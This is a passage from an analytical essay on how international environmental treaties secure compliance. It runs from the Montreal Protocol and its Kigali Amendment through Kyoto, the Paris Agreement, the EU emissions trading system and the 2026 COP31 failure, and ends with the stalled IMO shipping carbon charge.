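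Sunstein builds on Environment Canada's 1997 study, *Montreal Protocol, 1987-1997*, to estimate global costs of $235 billion up to 2060. He compares this with $459 billion in avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials, and a larger sum for health. The study assumed that without the treaty the use of ozone-depleting chemicals would have kept growing at its historical rate, so it credited the protocol with any cuts that governments would have made anyway.

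### What brought the others in

A large gain for the United States doesn't explain why other governments agreed. Sunstein acknowledges this and points to the payments that developing countries needed and to the European governments that in 1987 wanted no more than a freeze. In a reply to a later version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw argued more broadly that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that governments may act for other reasons.

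A rival explanation is that industry changed sides once it had substitutes. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American companies expected to do well in the market for replacements. Some Europeans suspected that these companies had already developed substitutes in secret. But government restrictions on the old chemicals, first at home and then by treaty, gave companies part of their reason to invest in replacements. Imperial Chemical Industries followed the same course a few years after DuPont, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out.

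Others emphasise scientific and technical assessment. In 1986 an international review led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that growing CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, gives much of the credit for the later tightening of the limits to panels of technical experts, many of them from industry. Article 6 requires the parties to assess their limits at least every four years with the help of such panels. The experts could tell the parties which uses had working substitutes, which made it harder for companies to claim that a faster schedule was impossible.

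These explanations apply to different countries and times. The estimated benefits best explain why the United States led, substitutes and assessments best explain why the controls tightened quickly, and money and trade bans best explain why nearly every country joined. Each explanation depends on the low cost of replacing CFCs. If substitutes had been extremely expensive, the fund would have needed far more money, and members would have found a trade ban harder to maintain.

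Sunstein cites research that found many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the protocol required, which fits the selection argument, though he notes that they may have done so because they expected the obligations. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compares the emissions path set by the protocol with one projected from countries' behavior when each managed CFCs alone, and concludes that the treaty had a real effect. The comparison is persuasive only if countries would have continued that behavior after the discovery of the ozone hole, which had alarmed governments before they signed anything.

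### Exemptions, and help before punishment

The parties allow exceptions even to a complete phase-out. They let some countries keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers for years after the general deadline. Developed countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide for most purposes by 2005, but the parties can exempt a critical use when no feasible alternative exists. American fruit and vegetable growers relied heavily on methyl bromide. After a dispute that required a special meeting in 2004, the parties allowed the United States more than a third of its baseline use for 2005.

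An environmental group later asked a US federal appeals court to enforce the parties' conditions on this exemption. The court refused in 2006 because it considered the parties' decisions political commitments, not law that American judges could apply. It also saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make such law. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis in the United States, because in 1990 Congress told the EPA to speed up its schedule whenever the parties speed up theirs.

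States that miss their targets go before an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which the Copenhagen meeting set up in 1992. Another party, the secretariat or the state itself can raise a case. The committee looks for the cause and recommends a remedy to the full meeting of the parties. The remedy is usually a plan with dates, often with funding. The meeting can also issue a warning or suspend a state's rights under the protocol, including its right to trade in the chemicals.

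Russia was the most important early case of non-compliance. In 1995 it admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports over its objections and tied international aid to better reporting. Donors then paid to close the Russian plants, which stopped production at the end of 2000. The managerial view of compliance fits this case well, since Russia lacked money and benefited from the help. But the parties also used pressure, and refusing to cooperate would have made it harder for Russia to sell CFCs.

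### The CFC-11 emissions

This procedure depends on governments reporting their own production and trade honestly. CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, severely tested that reliance. Production for such uses should have ended everywhere by 2010. In May 2018 American government scientists and their colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries reported almost no production. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

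In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 another scientific team published an analysis of air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. The team modelled the winds that had carried the gas there and traced about 7,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

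China's government inspected foam factories, prosecuted offenders and promised better monitoring. Global emissions then fell quickly and by 2019 were near their level before the rise. The parties asked their expert panels for further studies but never formally found China in breach.

Exposure and domestic enforcement solved most of the problem without an international penalty. China had little reason to defend the practice, since its laws banned it and the profits went to small private firms. Detection also depended on luck, because the stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind of the factories. Large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace such a source.

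### Extending the treaty to climate

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned chemicals, do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. Developed countries began cutting HFCs in 2019 and must reduce their use by 85 per cent by 2036. China and most developing countries froze HFC use in 2024, while India, Iran and several other hot countries have until 2028 to do so. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

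The amendment added new substances, so each state had to ratify it. By September 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had done so, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026). They include the largest economies. China and India accepted the amendment in 2021, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers, which again hoped to sell the replacements, had lobbied for it. Iran says that American and Israeli attacks have delayed its ratification, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). From 2033, the amendment will ban trade in HFCs with states that have not ratified it.

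Donors have become less generous as this work has expanded. For 2024–2026 the parties gave the Multilateral Fund a record $965 million. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* reports that the United States later said repeatedly that this had been too much. The parties' expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.75 billion for 2027–2029, Refindustry (2026) reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that $360 million of this is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The $695 million is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate, and some developing countries may cite Article 5 if they fall behind.

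Verification has also left some emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, unexplained. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, these emissions exceed what reports and industrial estimates can explain by 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes a year. The parties' experts have found no new source to explain the gap. More measuring stations would help, but EcoPortal reports that possible host countries worry about legal liability and control over their data. At the same meeting, the parties could not agree on whether the secretariat should prepare detailed reports on illegal trade that cover online marketplaces. Even under this treaty, states accept majority rule over their chemical use more readily than closer scrutiny of activity on their territory.

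### The state of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol bans. According to projections in the scientific assessment of 2022, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) reported that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. When the hole was at its worst, the amount of missing ozone was more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. Weather affects the size of the hole in any one year, so the long decline in chlorine is stronger evidence that the cuts are working.

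The ozone layer may take longer to recover because of an old exemption. The protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, since negotiators expected only about 0.5 per cent to escape and believed that such use would shrink. An April 2026 study, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties postponed a decision on the exemption in 2025. They could not end it by adjusting the limits, because it is part of the treaty's definition of production. They would need an amendment, and each state could decide whether to ratify it.

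## Climate: from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement

Climate negotiators copied the structure of the ozone treaties. In 1992 they agreed on a treaty without firm limits, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Five years later they added the Kyoto Protocol, which bound developed countries to limit their emissions. But cutting greenhouse gases was likely to cost far more than replacing CFCs, because every large economy ran on coal, oil and gas.

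Sunstein compared the costs and benefits of the Kyoto and Montreal Protocols for the United States, using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto. The Kyoto Protocol would have cost the country about $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, whereas the Montreal Protocol's benefits were about 170 times its cost. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage considerably, but even a benefit ten times larger would not have covered Kyoto's cost in this calculation.

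### Kyoto's targets and penalties

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. It required industrialised countries to cut their overall emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012 (UNFCCC, *Kyoto Protocol*, 2023). Each industrialised country negotiated its own target at the conference. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

Each target set an emissions budget for the whole five years, so one cold winter could not put a country in breach. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised a 6 per cent cut could emit 470 million tonnes over the period. If it needed more, it could buy unused allowances from other countries or credits from projects in developing countries.

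Expert teams reviewed each country's accounts, and a Compliance Committee dealt with problems. One branch gave advice, while the enforcement branch could rule against a state without its consent. According to the UNFCCC, a country that exceeded its budget had to make up the difference in the next period, plus 30 per cent. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could no longer sell allowances. If the country in the example emitted 520 million tonnes, it would exceed its budget by 50 million and lose 65 million from the next one.

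Klaus Toepfer, then head of the UN Environment Programme, said in 2006 that this system gave the protocol "teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006). The enforcement branch had some effect on bookkeeping. In 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of faulty accounts and restored its rights later that year, after Greece corrected the accounts.

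The penalty for excess emissions was much weaker, because it was a deduction from the country's next emissions budget, and the protocol set targets only up to 2012. Later targets required an amendment, which any country could decline to accept. A country that expected to lose 65 million tonnes could refuse a second target, or demand one that was 65 million tonnes looser. Even if it accepted the deduction, it had in effect borrowed from its next budget at a little over 5 per cent a year, and the only penalty for missing the next target was another deduction.

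The penalty also had an uncertain legal basis. Article 18 of the protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences. The parties instead set up the compliance system in 2005 by an ordinary decision. That year's decisions, published by UNFCCC, left the parties to settle its legal form, and they never adopted the amendment. Any party could also leave the protocol on one year's notice.

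### The exits from Kyoto

| Country | Limit for 2008–2012, compared with 1990 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 per cent below | Signed in 1998, never ratified |
| Canada | 6 per cent below | Ratified in 2002, left in December 2012 |
| Japan | 6 per cent below | Met its target with the help of purchased credits, refused a second one |
| Russia | The same level | Stayed far below its limit, refused a second one |
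| European Union (15 members) | 8 per cent below | Met its target, accepted a second one |

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that bound developed countries without also setting dated commitments for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it.

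The American refusal to ratify gave Russia a great deal of leverage. The protocol could enter into force only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent and Russia for 17 per cent, so without the United States the other countries needed Russia. Moscow ratified in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. It obtained this support for accepting a target that required no new cuts, since its emissions had already fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry.

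Canada was the clearest case of a state facing a costly duty it had already accepted. Its emissions were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said buying enough credits to comply would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended and well before the enforcement branch could have ruled on Canada's total. Canadian law did not stop the government either. Parliament had passed an act in 2007 requiring compliance, but a federal court declined to enforce it, and a new parliamentary majority repealed it in 2012.

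Japan instead met its first target and then refused a second, arguing that a treaty covering only about a quarter of world emissions was unfair and ineffective. Russia also refused a second target. Both countries stayed in the protocol without targets, so they broke no rule.

The parties agreed on a second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020, in the Doha Amendment of December 2012. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. Meanwhile, the European Union and a few others had applied their new targets without being legally bound by them.

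### What Kyoto did to emissions

Igor Shishlov and colleagues (2016) found that all 36 countries that took full part in the first period complied, nine of them only by buying allowances or credits. Compliance was universal partly because the count excludes the United States and Canada. Some of the fall in emissions also came from the decline of communist industry and the recession that began in 2008, rather than from the treaty.

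Two statistical studies tried to isolate the protocol's effect on emissions. In *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019), Nada Maamoun used countries without targets to estimate what countries with targets would have emitted without the protocol. She concluded that it had lowered their emissions by about 7 per cent. This method requires comparable countries without targets, which are hard to find because nearly every rich country had a target.

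Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) addressed the selection problem differently in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which of 40 countries would take on Kyoto targets. States that support one multilateral project tend to support others, but joining a criminal court should not itself change a country's emissions. They also found that domestic emissions fell by about 7 per cent. The reduction disappeared when they added the emissions from making imported goods, because the countries with targets were importing more of their carbon-intensive goods. Kyoto thus probably changed what some governments did at home, but with much less benefit to the atmosphere.

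### What Paris requires

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced centrally negotiated targets with pledges that each state writes for itself, known as nationally determined contributions. This approach is called pledge and review, because states choose their own commitments and then examine one another's progress. The parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but no body divides the necessary cuts among them.

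| What binds a state | What the state decides |
|---|---|
| Submit a new pledge every five years | How large the cut is and which gases and industries it covers |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at fulfilling the pledge | Which measures to use |
| Report on emissions and progress, and undergo expert review | How to respond to the findings |
| Provide climate finance, if it is a developed country | How much to provide |

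Each pledge is supposed to go beyond the last one, and every five years the parties take stock of their collective progress. Diplomats call this cycle a ratchet, though no mechanism stops a state from backsliding. A compliance committee can open a case when a state fails to submit a pledge, but the agreement requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Unlike Kyoto's targets, the cycle of pledges has no end date.

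The American constitution helped to shape this design. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. American negotiators insisted on "should", because a new binding target would probably have required approval by two-thirds of the Senate. The secretariat read out the change as a technical correction minutes before the parties adopted the text. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that President Obama could then join on his own authority because the Senate had unanimously approved the framework convention in 1992. President Trump was also able to leave the agreement on his own authority.

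### A decade of pledges

Governments have often neglected even the procedural duties. About 95 per cent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and only 64 of 197 had submitted one by October, according to Carbon Trust's *Did COP30 pass four key tests on emissions, finance, forests and adaptation?*. Even the European Union, which regularly urges others to do more, didn't submit its pledge until November, days before the annual conference. World emissions have kept rising, and the pledges made by October implied a cut of 10 per cent by 2035, about a sixth of what the 1.5°C goal requires.

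Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg have tested the logic of such agreements in laboratory games. In a 2012 experiment, players could pay to keep their group from crossing a threshold that would cost everyone a large sum. The players first proposed a group target and announced individual pledges, but neither was binding. Groups that knew where the threshold lay nearly always paid enough to avoid it, but cooperation collapsed in groups that did not know, even though their players had agreed on a common goal.

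Their 2016 study, *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, added a stage in which players reviewed each other's pledges and contributions. The review led groups to set higher targets and make larger pledges but hardly affected what they contributed. Much the same happened after Paris. However, the players were individuals who met for an hour or so and had no voters, courts or industries to answer to. Such a game also cannot capture the effect of repeating the cycle over decades.

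Supporters of the Paris Agreement see the lack of those elements as a strength. Almost every country joined, including China, India and, for a time, the United States, whereas Kyoto's second period bound countries with only a small share of world emissions. Because governments make new pledges at regular intervals, they can raise them as technology becomes cheaper. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with projections of 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries probably explain much of the improvement. Paris may have encouraged investment in them, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from that of industrial policy, especially China's.

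Domestic courts have sometimes given climate pledges legal force that the treaty does not. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court relied on the Paris temperature goal, which German law had adopted. Parliament responded by raising the 2030 target from a 55 to a 65 per cent cut in emissions and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

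This route works best where governments already obey their courts. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) asked more than 800 experts how credible countries' pledges were. The experts rated the most ambitious pledges, such as Europe's, as the most credible. Victor and his colleagues argue that stable political institutions account for much of this. If so, pledge and review is least effective in countries with less stable institutions, where pledges most need outside support.

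Critics argue that the Paris Agreement attracted so many countries because it requires little of them. A state can meet every legal duty with a weak pledge, and it can miss a strong pledge without penalty. This fits well with Barrett's account of treaties that draw in every country by requiring very little. But his usual remedy, a trade penalty on countries that stay out, is much harder to use for climate than for CFCs, because nearly everything that countries trade is made using fossil fuels.

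### The European Union accepts a cap

Members of the European Union have accepted much more central control. Since 2005, power stations and heavy industry have needed an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At first, each government proposed its own national cap, subject to review by the European Commission, the Union's executive. Governments handed out too many allowances, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. When the Commission cut the national caps for the next period, Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 the court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

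By then the members had already agreed to replace the national caps with a single European one from 2013. The new cap shrinks every year without a further vote. A company short of allowances pays at least 100 euros for each missing tonne and still owes the allowances. Kyoto's enforcement branch could only deduct tonnes from a budget that a government might never accept, whereas under the European system national authorities can fine firms at once. If a government fails to apply the law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines.

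The court has also upheld central decisions that a member opposed. In 2015 the Union created a reserve that takes surplus allowances off the market and so supports their price. Poland, which depended heavily on coal, argued that the measure required unanimity, but it lost in 2018 and stayed in the system.

Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) estimated that the EU Emissions Trading System cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the total. They used emissions from sectors outside the cap to estimate what the capped sectors would have emitted without it. The effect was modest, but carbon prices were low at the time.

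States accepted this cap within a legal order they had already joined for other reasons. Its courts, majority voting and fines existed before the cap. Poorer members also receive extra allowances to sell. Leaving the cap would mean leaving the Union, with its market and subsidies. Britain left the Union in 2020 and then set up a similar cap of its own. Members still resist when costs reach households. In late 2025 they agreed to postpone a second cap, on fuel for heating and road transport, by a year.

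The Union also charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, which reduces the advantage of producing outside the cap. Developing countries object to this as a unilateral trade measure. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that these complaints came up again at the 2026 climate conference.

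### The United States leaves twice, then leaves the convention

Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement lasted only a few months, because President Biden rejoined in February 2021. The second took effect faster, because the three-year bar on giving notice had expired. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and left one year later, according to the United Nations depositary notice *United States of America* (2025).

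The United States then gave notice on 27 February 2026 that it would leave the framework convention itself, effective 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention and the first country to announce that it would leave.

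The convention imposes few costly duties, so leaving it saves the United States little, and it could make returning harder. Sengupta explains in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* that some experts think a future president could simply rejoin, while others believe the Senate would have to approve the convention again by a two-thirds vote. The secretariat also loses a member that normally paid about a fifth of its core budget. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, covered the missing US contribution in 2025.

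Under Biden, the United States pledged to cut its emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. The Paris Agreement did not oblige it to meet that target, and it has now left the procedures that would have required it to report its progress.

### The world court's opinion

The International Court of Justice took a stricter view of states' obligations in a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The court found that a state's discretion over its Paris pledge is limited. The pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and the state must make a serious effort to fulfil it.

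The judges also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate. They rejected the argument, made by several large emitters, that the climate treaties alone defined their duties. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and, if there is a sufficient causal link between the breach and the harm, pay compensation. On this reading, leaving the treaties does not free the United States from all its obligations.

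An advisory opinion is not binding, however, and the court can decide a dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. The opinion may have more effect in national courts, or as a bargaining tool. Hindustan Times' *‘COP-llapse’ in Turkey* reports that Harj Narulla, a lawyer who advised the Solomon Islands, said after the 2026 conference that states would consider going to international courts if negotiations did not deliver what they needed.

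### Antalya, November 2026

That conference, the 31st of the convention's parties, met in Antalya, Turkey. The United States sent no delegation. The conference ended on 22 November, two days late, without the political statement that usually sums up such meetings. A Hindustan Times editorial, *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*, called this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009. *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* (Winters and Bittle, 2026) reports that more than 90 countries, including Britain, the Marshall Islands and the whole European Union, objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The rejected draft had acknowledged that warming would reach about 2.6°C even if every government carried out its present plan.

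Accounts differ on who was to blame. Saudi Arabia and Russia worked to keep any mention of fossil fuels out of the text, according to allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart*. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, blame the European Union (EU) for threatening to walk out. Sources in the Turkish presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions, but that the EU then objected over trade.

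The damage to the Paris system was limited, because such statements are customary and no treaty requires them. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the parties still adopted 46 decisions, including on finance and carbon markets. Outside the formal talks, more than 75 countries backed a pledge to raise electricity's share of energy use to 35 per cent by 2035. But the parties failed to agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain. Such guidance might have made the pledges easier to compare and judge.

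The climate parties have never adopted a general voting rule, so a single country can block a decision, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* notes. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a large majority can tighten the limits for everyone. Changing how the climate parties make decisions was on the agenda in Antalya, but they could not reach consensus and postponed the issue to their next meeting, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. The climate convention lets three-quarters of those voting adopt an amendment as a last resort, but the amendment would bind only the states that accept it.

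## The proposed carbon price on shipping at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules on safety and pollution at sea, has 176 member states. It can adopt rules over a minority's objections, whereas a single country can block a decision at the climate conferences. International shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 most of the governments that voted backed a charge on these emissions, which a central fund would collect. By December 2026 governments had twice put off adopting the charge, although the voting rules seemed to favour it.

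### How the pollution convention changes

The charge would become part of MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. MARPOL keeps its technical rules in annexes, and Annex VI deals with air pollution. The annex has 111 parties, which together account for roughly 97 per cent of the world fleet by tonnage, according to Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework*. Article 16, which acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986) reproduces, sets out how the parties amend an annex:

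1. The IMO circulates the proposal at least six months before its Marine Environment Protection Committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
3. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if one-third of them do so, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not opted out.

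Under the IMO's tacit acceptance rule, a party accepts an amendment unless it objects. With 111 parties, 37 objections would stop an amendment. The World Health Organization uses a similar rule for its health regulations. The committee can instead choose express acceptance, which requires two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of world tonnage, to actively accept an amendment. The amendment then binds only the parties that have accepted it.

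The tonnage test counts ships by the flag they fly. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register around two-fifths of the world's tonnage. The United States registers very little, so it can't block an amendment with its own fleet and has to win over other governments.

### Why silence worked for technical rules

Early shipping conventions required governments to actively accept each amendment. Governments amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Much of this failure was probably due to slow paperwork rather than opposition. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

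Many of these changes were uncontroversial. For example, a revision of the inspection scheme for older oil tankers took effect in March 2008 without objection from any party, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*. The committee later used the same procedure to make ships report their fuel consumption.

Shipowners also have good reason to want common standards, because a ship calls at many ports and a single rule is easier to follow than a different one in each country. If competitors face the same rule, an owner can also pass on more of the cost. Under Article 16, amendments about a ship's structure normally apply only to vessels ordered after the change takes effect, which protects existing ships. The IMO normally decides by consensus, according to Mongabay, so negotiators have usually settled serious objections before the period for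 objecting begins.

Some expensive rules have also taken effect through tacit acceptance. In 2011 the committee voted for energy-efficiency standards for new ships over opposition from China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. A limit on sulphur in fuel forced most of the world fleet to change fuel or install cleaning equipment in 2020. So cost and opposition from large states do not always defeat an amendment. But shipowners paid shipyards and fuel suppliers to comply, and no international body collected the money.

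The IMO cannot enforce its conventions itself. The state where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for enforcing them, while port states can inspect visiting ships and sometimes detain them.

### How the charge would work

The proposal, called the Net-Zero Framework, combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions. It would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. These ships emit 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025).

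Each year a ship's operator would calculate the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy used. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) explains that the calculation includes emissions from extracting, producing and delivering the fuel as well as burning it, so an operator could not meet the standard with a fuel that burns cleanly but causes high emissions when it is made.

The framework compares the result with two targets, both of which tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that beats the stricter target earns credits that its owner can save for a limited time or sell to the owner of a dirtier ship. If a ship misses the stricter target, its owner must pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two targets and $380 for each tonne above the looser one.

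Suppose the stricter target is 77 grams per megajoule of energy and the looser one is 90. A ship emits 95 grams per megajoule and uses 200 million megajoules a year, roughly the energy in 5,000 tonnes of fuel oil.

| Part of the excess | Per megajoule | Over the year | Price per tonne | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the looser target | 5 grams | 1,000 tonnes | $380 | $380,000 |
| Between the two targets | 13 grams | 2,600 tonnes | $100 | $260,000 |

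The owner would owe $640,000, or could cover part of the excess with credits from cleaner ships. Depending on fuel prices, the charge might also lead the owner to switch to a cleaner fuel. In October 2026 fuel oil in Singapore cost $22.78 per gigajoule (1,000 megajoules) and sustainable methanol $48.47, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Replacing a gigajoule of this ship's fuel oil with methanol would avoid at most 95 kilograms of emissions. That would save up to about $36 at the higher carbon price, more than the extra fuel cost of nearly $26, but only up to $9.50 at the lower carbon price. If the ship's engines could burn methanol, the owner would buy enough to reach the looser target and pay the lower carbon price on the remaining excess emissions.

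The framework therefore also rewards the use of fuels with zero or near-zero emissions. A central fund, financed by the charges, would pay for these rewards and help developing countries with the transition. Schuler (2025), in *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, gives an estimate of up to $15 billion a year in revenue from 2030. That is more than forty times the yearly average of the ozone fund's record budget.

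According to LISCR, the October 2025 draft did not settle how the fund would be used or who would allocate it, leaving both to later guidelines. A state that accepted the charge would therefore have accepted part of the central body's authority before knowing its terms. Hurd describes this kind of open-ended power at the United Nations.

### Approval, then two delays

| Meeting | Decision | Vote |
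|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Approved the draft | 63 for, 16 against |
| October 2025 | Postponed adoption for a year | 57 for, 49 against, 21 abstaining |
| April–May 2026 | Continued negotiations | – |
| November–December 2026 | Agreed to draft a new text | No adoption vote |

Saudi Arabia called the April 2025 vote, in which the draft framework needed only a simple majority. Excluding abstentions, about 80 per cent of votes were in favour. China, India, Brazil, Japan and the whole European Union were among the supporters, and the opponents were oil producers. UCL's *IMO MEPC 83 readout* (2025) predicted that governments would adopt the framework that October.

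Schuler reports that before and during the October session, the United States threatened supporters, especially developing countries, with tariffs and sanctions. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports that it also threatened visa restrictions. Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework* quotes President Trump as writing that the United States would "not adhere to it any way, shape, or form". Singapore then proposed a one-year delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it.

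The result does not show how many governments would have voted against the charge itself. Some that voted for the delay may have wanted more time or hoped to avoid a confrontation. The 127 delegations that took part also outnumbered the parties to Annex VI, and only those parties can adopt an amendment to it. But if support for the framework had matched opposition to the delay, it would have had 46 per cent of the vote, excluding abstentions, far short of the required two-thirds.

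The United States and Saudi Arabia also pressed for express acceptance, and the draft still contained both methods when the session broke off. Governments that feared retaliation could have stopped the charge by doing nothing under express acceptance, whereas their inaction under tacit acceptance would have helped bring it into force.

In spring 2026 nearly 100 delegations gave their views, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). The framework remained the basis for talks, but members could propose changes. Biofuels Digest's *IMO Net-Zero Framework survives MEPC 84* (2026) reports that the US State Department claimed to have secured consideration of alternatives without carbon pricing, and that other delegations disputed this interpretation.

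Negotiators met again from 23 to 27 November but could not agree on a text. Most states that spoke still wanted two targets, a central fund and cash rewards, according to a UCL readout described in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Support was also growing for letting shipowners contribute directly to projects rather than pay into the fund.

The IMO had reserved 4 December for a special session to consider adoption, but it instead extended the committee's ordinary meeting to that day and did not reopen the special session (PortNews, 2026). Gao (2026) reports that Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision at a press conference that day. He argued that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. He also said that talks in April 2027 would deal with the new text rather than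 reconsider the original framework.

The outline for that text is weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) says that it begins with a single target path, which would later split into two, but gives neither the levels nor the date of the split. Companies that missed their target could invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. A draft report that Lloyd's List obtained also left open the possibility of voluntary payments or none, according to the Greek business newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*.

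### Who wants the charge, and who does not

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners and operators, wants global rules soon. Large ships last about 25 years, so owners are reluctant to order ships that run on new fuels while they don't know what rules will apply. The Chamber also wants an IMO measure to replace regional carbon prices, such as the European Union's, so that owners do not pay twice for the same emissions.

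Pacific island states see the carbon price as a matter of survival and compensation. They originally asked for a flat levy on all shipping emissions, so the framework was already a compromise for them. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said after the December meeting that his country might go to international courts over the issue.

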